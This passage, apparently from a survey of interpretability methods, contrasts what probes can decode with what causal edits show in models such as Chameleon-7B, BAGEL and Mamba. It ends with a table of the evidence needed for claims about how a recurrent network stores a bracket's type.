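An edit's effect also depends on the layer where it is made. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on Chameleon-7B was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, while an intervention had its greatest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes were informative at only some layers, and editing along a single direction had no effect. Even a direction that changes behaviour may combine several features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from such a direction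 and examines whether the features most closely aligned with it produce its effect.

A claim of use should also specify the output. Wang and Reid's edits to Mamba's state often made the model name a new concept but rarely made it draw the right inference from that concept, while Yarden and colleagues' gate patching changed the very answer that the task required. For an earlier bracket in a recurrent network, the claims and the evidence they need are:

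| Claim | Evidence needed | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the bracket's type | Accuracy above the best guess without the state, on fresh strings | Common answers or repeated strings |
| Training made the type easier to read | A better score than on an untrained copy, with the same amount of probe data | The architecture carries the type forward anyway |
| The state stores the type in a simple form | A short code length, and a score that doesn't depend on a probe able to learn random labels for recent histories | The probe computes the answer |
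| The network remembers the bracket | A better prediction than from all the other symbols alone | The probe infers the type from other symbols |
| The network can use the type | Edits to what the probe reads change later predictions more than random edits of the same size | The information is left over and has no effect |
| The network does use the type in its normal operation | Exchanging only the type between two ordinary states flips the prediction for that bracket and no other | The edit adds new information or damages something else |
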